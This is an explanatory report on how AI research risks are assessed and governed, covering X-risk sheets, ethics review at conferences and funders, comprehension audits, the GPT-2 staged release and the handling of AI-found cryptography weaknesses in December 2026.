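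Hendrycks and Mazeika reject this kind of trade-off for existential risks, or x-risks, which they define as risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine makes failure ten times less likely. Most systems can reach a point where they are reliable enough. They argue that no such point exists for existential risks, and that developers should keep adding nines, because humanity could not recover from even one failure.

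A $5 billion attack would be terrible but recoverable, so their argument does not strictly apply to it. The argument still suggests a sensible practice of using expected values for ordinary harms and setting a separate ceiling for catastrophic ones. The drawback is that almost anyone can imagine a remote catastrophe and use it to block almost any project. A team can guard against this by asking for a plausible sequence of events leading to the disaster and looking for the easiest place to interrupt it.

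### Model cards, datasheets and X-risk sheets

Risk registers usually stay inside an organisation. Outsiders learn about a model mainly from its public documentation.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet explains why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses are suitable, and who maintains it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance for different groups of people and in different conditions. Model cards also cover ethical considerations, including risks and safeguards.

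The invented group's datasheet would show whether the training data included unrepaired flaws. Its model card would report how many flaws the model found and which uses the group advises against. These documents mostly record how a team identified, analysed and treated risks. They seldom explain the release decision, including which alternatives the team considered and who approved it, so a reader usually cannot tell whether the team considered withholding the model. Formats also vary. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates for public AI documentation, which it plans to pass to a standards organisation after further comment, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

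Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a different kind of record, the X-Risk Sheet, for papers on AI safety. It has 15 questions, seven with written answers and eight with a box to tick:

- Questions 1 to 4 are about how the work might reduce existential risk, directly or indirectly, and what future disaster it could help prevent.
- Questions 5 to 8 are tick-boxes for possible weaknesses, such as fragile results, dependence on human reliability, or a conflict with commercial value.
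- Questions 9 to 14 are about whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general capabilities. In question 10 the researchers must argue against themselves by describing a way in which their work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer.
- Question 15 leaves room for anything else, including doubts.

One completed example covers a well-known paper on adversarial training, a technique that makes a model harder to fool by training it on inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that the paper's method reduces capabilities, but that other research on adversarial training has improved language models. They also tick the box for competitive pressure, because the technique lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises training costs, and most real-world image classifiers don't use it. They explain that a tick here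 is evidence that a method will not be viable unless firm regulations require it, even though their own tool is meant for voluntary use.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that cyberdefence research focus on clearly defensive tools, such as threat detectors, and avoid automated penetration testers, which probe systems for weaknesses much as an attacker would. The invented group's model finds flaws, which makes it closer to a penetration tester, and the group would have to admit this to answer question 10 on the sheet honestly.

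The sheet works best as an aid to thinking. It contains no probabilities and no threshold for stopping work, and Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer is decisive. They provide completed examples but no evidence that filling in the sheet changes what researchers do.

### What gets in the way in companies

Companies have more money and staff for this work than a university group does, yet many still do it late or superficially. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, mostly based on interviews, of people who build AI in companies. They found that practices had improved. In the early studies, which date from 2019, tests for bias often depended on a keen individual or began with a casual conversation. Studies since 2023 describe more specialist staff, established procedures, and wider use of model cards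 and datasheets.

The most common obstacles were a lack of organisational support and a lack of knowledge, each of which came up in more than 120 of the studies. Teams had to fit their risk work into product developers' timetables, and some had time only for superficial checks. Managers often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Many practitioners feared that the process was becoming a box-ticking exercise, and some of their colleagues moved to better-resourced work. Start-ups struggled more than large companies.

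Lack of knowledge does the most damage at the analysis step. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Analysis done this way produces paperwork and makes teams overconfident that their models are fair.

More than 100 studies reported that guidance and tools were too general to use in daily work. Many of the tools check a model's finished outputs but give little help with early choices, such as which problem to solve and which data to collect.

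Outside advice was hard to get as well. Experts were expensive and rarely available at the right time, and privacy rules made it difficult for developers of medical AI to share data with clinicians. Users mostly became involved after the main features were complete. When one company builds on another's model, both may lack some of the information they need to assess the risk.

Citing current or expected laws was one of the more effective ways for practitioners to win resources for this work. They could present a risk assessment as a condition of doing business, where an appeal to ethics might have failed. Arguments about profit and reputation also helped, but Deng and colleagues describe companies that used fairness tools mainly for public relations. These findings suggest that professional norms are not enough by themselves, at least in companies where managers control the budget.

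Most of the studies in the review rely on what people told interviewers. Only two were controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Most also concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different. The review therefore provides very little evidence about which procedures prevent harm, though it provides a good deal about what people find difficult.

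### When AI agents do the research

Every step of the cycle depends on somebody understanding the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that it is becoming unsafe to assume that anyone does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, has admitted to barely looking at raw code any more. In randomised experiments, developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well than those who learned without it, and were not significantly faster on average.

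Bodkin and colleagues also examined how people review code in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for changes without them. Reviewers writing about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code would produce roughly this drop. Comments are only a proxy for reviewers' attention, and the AI companies' private projects may differ.

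They propose a comprehension audit, which resembles a doctoral oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. The auditors then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Together, they must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process behind the work, and be familiar with the findings and the analysis. They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can.

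The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not be punished, because researchers who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to bluff.

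Auditors could check only a sample. If a proportion *f* of all the work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work is failing, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only one piece in 20 is failing, they have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding an isolated gap, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors pursue warning signs.

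They estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. A large AI company could easily spare that time, but a university group could not spare about 45 hours of auditing for each piece of work.

No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their own grading rules as immature. They expect competition to tempt companies to weaken the audits, and favour making them compulsory in time. Even with better grading, the audits would leave out the causes of a model's behaviour, where some of the most serious risks may lie. They would also show only whether anyone is in a position to assess a risk. The team would still have to assess it, because a system can be dangerous even when the team understands it well.

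### Teams that judge their own risks

One objection to the whole cycle is that the people who estimate a risk usually want the work to go ahead. The invented group would gain a publication and some recognition from open release, while any break-ins would harm strangers. To justify the release, the group only has to persuade itself that open weights add half a percentage point of risk instead of a full point. It could do this without being dishonest, by resolving a few uncertain judgments in its own favor.

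If an outsider made the estimate instead of the team, they would lack the team's inside knowledge. NIST recommends that regular assessments involve internal experts who did not do the main development work, or independent assessors. The invented group could do a simple version of this in an afternoon by asking a security researcher from another department to estimate the same risks before seeing the group's figures. The group could then record both sets of numbers and the reasons for any large difference. Someone whose name will not be on the paper should make the final decision.

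This would catch honest over-optimism, but it would not restrain an organisation determined to release. Deng and colleagues point out that when a company pays outside evaluators, it chooses what they assess and on what terms, so their work is not truly independent. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits a strong protection against such conflicts of interest when the company cannot choose its auditor. Deng and colleagues also found that few companies have a review board of the kind Reich calls for, and that existing boards often lack clear authority, resources or a real place in the development process.

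## Ethics checks by conferences and funders

Conferences and funders are among the few outside bodies that can make a research team answer questions about risk, because they control publication and money. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and three of the most important are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

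Before 2020, authors rarely raised ethical questions themselves. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) studied 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS introduced a broader impact statement that had to cover good and bad consequences for society. It did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. It was unclear how the statement could affect a paper's acceptance. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, yet their call for papers said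 they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements consisted only of "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The rate ranged from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, but Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed the same emphasis on positive effects when they read 300 randomly chosen statements. Some authors left out negative effects or declared that there were none.

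Efficiency was the most common theme in those 300 statements, at 30%, and authors often did not explain how it would benefit society. Bias came up in 24% and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed effects on the media, chiefly misinformation, although disinformation was among AI researchers' top worries in a survey by O'Donovan's team four years later. A few statements were specific and candid. One team warned that its algorithm for helping to plan the work of community health workers might encourage employers to replace those workers with automated calls. Another team made the marginal-risk argument that its method only improved on existing technology and so was unlikely to make misuse easier.

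In a survey of 50 researchers cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the large majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Some may have misunderstood what NeurIPS wanted, because funders such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) already asked applicants about "broader impacts". In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues observe that the funders' wording emphasizes public benefit and gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the requirement prompted some real reflection, but that authors had few incentives to engage deeply and no standard of quality to meet.

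### Checklists, codes and ethics flags

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they discussed potential negative effects on society. In this year's handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms and limitations. Answering "no" is usually not a reason to reject a paper. However, any discussion of harm in the main paper now counts towards the page limit, which leaves less room for the results.

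NeurIPS also has a Code of Ethics, formally adopted in 2023. In most of the clauses on social impact, NeurIPS asks authors to consider or disclose something, but a few clauses are prohibitions. For example, the conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors who break the code can lose their paper's published status, and the organisers may inform their employers.

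A paper goes through ethics review in these steps:

1. A technical reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the reviews, flags a possible violation of the code.
2. Ethics reviewers, who are separate volunteers, comment on the risks and recommend changes.
3. The authors read the comments and can reply.
4. The technical reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account in their decision.
5. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality.

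Ethics reviewers advise on papers but cannot reject them. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) stresses that the process is not a punishment and says that researchers whose papers were rejected for gross violations have received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

The other two conferences, ICML and ICLR, leave authors at least as much freedom. ICML's 2026 call for papers allows an impact statement of any length outside the eight-page limit. ICLR presents its code of ethics as principles, not prescriptions. For 2027, it requires a statement on the use of AI but only recommends one on ethics. Smaller conferences borrow from these rules. *Ethics* (2026), the code of the European conference ECML PKDD, is modeled on ICLR's code and, through it, draws on the ACM Code.

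Rejection on ethical grounds is very rare. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the changes in time. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that the language-processing conference accepted seven papers conditionally that year, mostly requiring the authors to clarify how they had handled research on people.

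### How reliable the flags are

As a test, the organisers of the 2021 conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. So whether a paper went to ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%, based on percentages from Samy Bengio and colleagues. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers just because they disliked them. Others had missed papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the chairs found those papers only by searching for keywords late in the process.

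Little had improved a year later. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that they had to read by hand 115 papers that reviewers had flagged without selecting a specific issue, and that they found no apparent problem in 103 of them. In the separate datasets and benchmarks track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent ethical issue. The other 31 had confirmed issues, four of them serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

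The share of flagged papers fell from 4.4% in 2022 to 3.8% in 2023. Because flags are so inconsistent, the drop could mean that reviewers had become less watchful, or that they had received clearer instructions and raised fewer false alarms. These explanations are as plausible as the chairs' interpretation in NeurIPS (2023), that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

### What authors change after a flag

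A flag could still help if it led authors to fix a problem before they submitted the paper elsewhere. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested this at ICLR, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. They found 2,498 flagged submissions between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of those 1,857 to a later public version and compared the two versions.

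| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 teams in the last row made changes such as removing identifying details from data, adding safety tests or restricting access to what they released. The other 370 did not change the research itself.

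The 17% figure probably understates how often authors respond to a real problem, because some of the flags were mistaken. If roughly a third of the 446 papers had nothing to fix, as the 2021 NeurIPS figures suggest, the 76 teams would make up about a quarter of the rest. Nishi and colleagues also could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Even on a generous reading, most authors with a real problem seem to have changed little.

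To find out why, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Three of the 25 authors the team approached agreed to an interview, and one of them compared peer review to a "coin flip". The NeurIPS experiment with two committees offers some support for that comparison.

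In 2021, NeurIPS accepted eight papers on the condition that their authors make ethics-related changes, and all of them did. Eight papers are too few to prove much, but they fit the view that authors act on ethical criticism when something they want depends on it.

### Claims of benefit

Ethics reviewers look for harms, but hardly anyone checks the benefits that papers promise. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue that machine learning researchers often claim their work will help society but support the claim only with scores on standard tests. One paper they cite described facial recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance", but a facial recognition error led to the false arrest of Robert Williams.

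Kou and colleagues argue that promises of social benefit help researchers win money and influence, and that later papers cite these promises as though someone had shown them to be true. They are responding to a common defence, that a scientist's job is to build better models and that nobody trained scientists to assess social effects. Their reply is persuasive, since authors who find social effects too hard to assess can leave the promises out.

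Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Rigor in AI* that the field equates rigour with the correct use of mathematical and computational methods, and that it should also ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions and which assumptions shaped the work. On this view, an exaggerated social claim is a scientific error, so technical reviewers, who have much more influence over acceptance than ethics reviewers, could object to it without raising an ethics flag.

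### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University reviews some projects before they begin. American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect people who take part in research, but federal rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers those effects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it worked in its first year with a large AI grant programme at the university:

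1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal. It sets out the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, then explains how the project's design will reduce them.
2. The funder judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel those it wants to support.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
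4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must respond.
5. Those teams reply in writing or talk to a chair, and may go through several rounds.
6. The panel makes a recommendation. The funder has the final say, but releases no money until the process is complete.

The requirement to describe safeguards came from experience with early statements, in which researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, much as some NeurIPS authors had done.

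The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, then supported every proposal. Some teams made firm commitments. When the panel asked whether schools might use one group's planned AI tutors to replace teachers, the group agreed to design them for use with a teacher in the room. Other commitments were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper it published, but this would not stop an employer from building a version without them.

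Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they did not measure attitudes before the review and that a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The 58% is not comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because the first is based on what researchers said and the second on changes in their papers.

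By late 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter that Stanford HAI (2024) sent to the NSF. Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. One team was developing a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for help. In response, the panel wrote a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The letter does not report how often researchers kept their commitments, so the best evidence for the ESR is still that researchers value it.

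Larger funders have also checked ethics before awarding grants. Applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme filled in an ethics checklist, and independent experts screened many of the proposals shortlisted for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. In its letter, Stanford HAI urges the NSF to ask applicants about possible harms as well as benefits and to add reviewers who can judge the answers.

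### Timing, candour and unpublished work

Critics most often say that conference checks come too late. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments. Late checks can still affect what authors release, including whether they publish a dangerous result at all, but they can rarely change the choice of project. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require an early submission on ethics before the full paper. This would be hard for every paper. NeurIPS received 13,321 submissions in 2023 and had 396 ethics reviewers for the 502 flagged submissions. Stanford's panel needed about five years to review 160 proposals. Funders can act early more easily because they consider fewer projects and do so before the work starts. Conferences could limit early review to projects that involve personal data or an obvious potential for misuse.

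Critics also argue that authors write whatever will satisfy reviewers. The concessions that ICLR authors later dropped support this. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, propose that conferences new to ethics review make it voluntary at first, which would remove the incentive to game it. Bernstein and colleagues object that voluntary schemes reach only people who already care. The ESR's approach seems better because it is compulsory and requires specific design decisions, which a panel can check more easily than sincerity.

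The third criticism, and the hardest to answer, is that conferences and university funders have no control over research that a company pays for and never submits. They have considerable reach into industry, since about 39% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020 had at least one author from a company. But a company chooses what to submit, and it may keep its most capable models and the details of their training private. One reply is that norms spread from conferences to companies. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft and DeepMind cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own internal reviews. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies tie such reviews to resources they control, such as new posts. In AI, tying them to computing time would be even more effective. The company would still be reviewing itself, though, and outsiders would seldom learn what it had decided.

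Srikumar and colleagues accept that ethics review is still experimental, and ask the field to study its effects, try it in more conferences and journals, and create places where organisers can compare results. Nishi's team did this kind of study, and its main recommendation depends on the coordination that Srikumar and colleagues called for. Authors would confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag and how they had responded to it. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the concern without showing the earlier reviews to the people judging the paper.

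Current practice works against a shared record of ethics flags. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, with good reason, since these could reveal who wrote it. Countries also differ in their laws and in how easily researchers can get access to an IRB, which is why NeurIPS did not make IRB approval compulsory in 2022. But conferences could share flags without all applying the same standard. NeurIPS, which already runs randomised experiments on its own reviewing, could pass on earlier flags for a random half of resubmitted papers and see whether those authors change more of their research.

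## Deciding what to publish and what to release

Research is usually finished by the time a reviewer raises an ethical concern, so the main decision left is how much of it to make public. Publishing lets other researchers check a result, build on it and prepare defences. It may also help someone who wants to do harm, and a team can rarely publish in a way that reaches only defenders. Publication norms are a field's shared expectations about when to publish and when to hold back.

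### Between full release and secrecy

Researchers have several choices besides publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What the team does | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds everything back until a set date or event | Defenders get time to prepare | The time is wasted if nobody is preparing |
| Staged release | Publishes in steps, often starting with a weaker version | The team can watch for misuse before the next step | Misuse may be hard to see |
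| Vetted access | Shares code or a model only with approved people | Useful research can continue | Somebody has to choose who gets in, and copies may leak |
| Private notice | First tells the people who can fix the problem | A fix can be ready before attackers hear of the problem | There may be nobody who can fix it |
| Finding without method | Announces a result but not how to reproduce it | Everyone at risk gets a warning | Outsiders cannot check the result |

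A team can combine these options. The hypothetical university group with the flaw-finding model could tell software makers about the flaws, wait for fixes, publish its paper, and share the model only with vetted security professionals. A company can also withhold a model entirely.

Restrictions can fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

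### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) choose among these options by asking whether a disclosure would help attackers or defenders more.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what the team shares. An original insight helps experts who had almost found it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. A team may therefore have good reason to publish a paper but not the weights.

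The considerations on the defenders' side are whether defenders already know about the danger, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it could reach everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers if the maker has first had time to prepare a patch. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

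A paper on how to make a dangerous virus may help an attacker immediately, while defenders may need years to develop a vaccine, if they can develop one at all. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. The case for publishing would be stronger if researchers could develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Defenders can also control materials instead of knowledge. For example, AI protein designers have pledged to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

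Shevlane and Dafoe think many AI results are harder to defend against than software flaws, because the weakness lies in people's habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Automatic detectors are of limited help, since an attacker can run fake text through a detector and use only what passes. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

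Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits such as scientific progress, economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. It also rests on general features of the field rather than a count of actual harms. A single answer for all of AI would be a mistake, because AI research has become more varied since 2020. For example, a model that finds software flaws raises much the same questions as the flaws themselves.

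Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to ignore whether another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This keeps many small marginal risks from adding up. But the rule makes sense only for results that are still unpublished, because withholding a copy of a public result protects nobody.

### GPT-2 and staged release

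The best-known experiment in restraint began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company declined to release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, including fake news and fake product reviews. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security.

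OpenAI released four versions over nine months. Their size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from larger versions and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models with other organisations |
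| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. According to the company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access to the full model.

Some findings about GPT-2 were worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

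Detection was not good enough either. OpenAI's final detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose one article in 100 is machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, 91% of its flags would be correct.

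In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model, while acknowledging that it could not know of every threat. It also reported that readers gave the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the previous version's 6.72, though the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can overlook the total increase across several releases.

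That little misuse was visible does not show that the delay prevented any. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easy it was. If people could get a similar model elsewhere and still did little visible harm with it, the more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, or that misuse was hard to detect.

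The reaction was mixed, and many of the arguments drew on computer security. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay from the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued for release by comparing the model to a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, released a similar model in full, arguing that defenders needed access to it. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI for considering misuse before release.

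Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI copied the approach and held back their largest models for a time. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. The experiment was useful as a rehearsal because it showed that competing laboratories would sometimes hold back models together, even though no law required it.

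### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

OpenAI continued this work with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. The Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which followed two years of meetings, made six recommendations.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Disclose more information in papers |
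| Individual researchers | 2. Make it normal to discuss the possible consequences of research |
| Research leaders | 3. Review those consequences earlier in a project |
| Research leaders | 4. Commend researchers who identify harmful consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers judge how well authors discuss consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Set up a separate process to review risky papers |

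Under the first recommendation, authors would explain what their work adds and why they did it, discuss its consequences, and report how much computing power they used. The computing figure matters for security because it indicates how much computing power an attacker would need to copy the work.

Under the fifth and sixth recommendations, peer reviewers would assess whether authors had thought seriously about harm, while a separate panel from several disciplines would decide whether a paper was too risky to publish as it stood. The panel could ask authors to remove details, release the work in stages, or share the code only with vetted people. If one group made both judgements, authors could improve their chances of publication by hiding the worst risks.

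The Partnership wanted most research published as widely as possible, with restrictions only in rare cases. It acknowledged that a published discussion of misuse could give criminals ideas and that a review could create a false sense of security. It also noted that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was withholding details out of caution or to protect trade secrets.

One proposal is that the field consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. That board once recommended removing parts of some research, then changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so we do not know whether the scientists would have followed its original advice. An AI board could not be sure that researchers would follow its advice either, unless a funder or publisher agreed to enforce it.

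### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently faced this decision over research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic had already published such work in July 2026, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

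Other findings stayed private, though hints got out. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports vague social media posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for the move to post-quantum cryptography to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that the NSA and two other government bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat" that same day. Yet the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

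Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on Saturday 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published.

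They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and said they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

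This resembles the usual practice in computer security, where a researcher tells the maker of a product about a flaw, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. But no single company makes the internet's cryptography, so the private notice went to a government. The NSA helps protect American networks and also gathers foreign intelligence, so it could use a secret weakness itself. The companies also gave no date for publishing the details, whereas security researchers often set a deadline to pressure the maker.

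Shevlane and Dafoe's questions still support much of what the companies did. The post-quantum standards offer a solution because they rest on different mathematics, but adoption is slow because each organisation has to find and replace the old cryptography in its own systems. Publishing the method now could help attackers long before most defenders had finished, but saying nothing would give defenders no reason to hurry. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacement may also come too late for some secrets, because an attacker who has already recorded old messages might be able to read them later.

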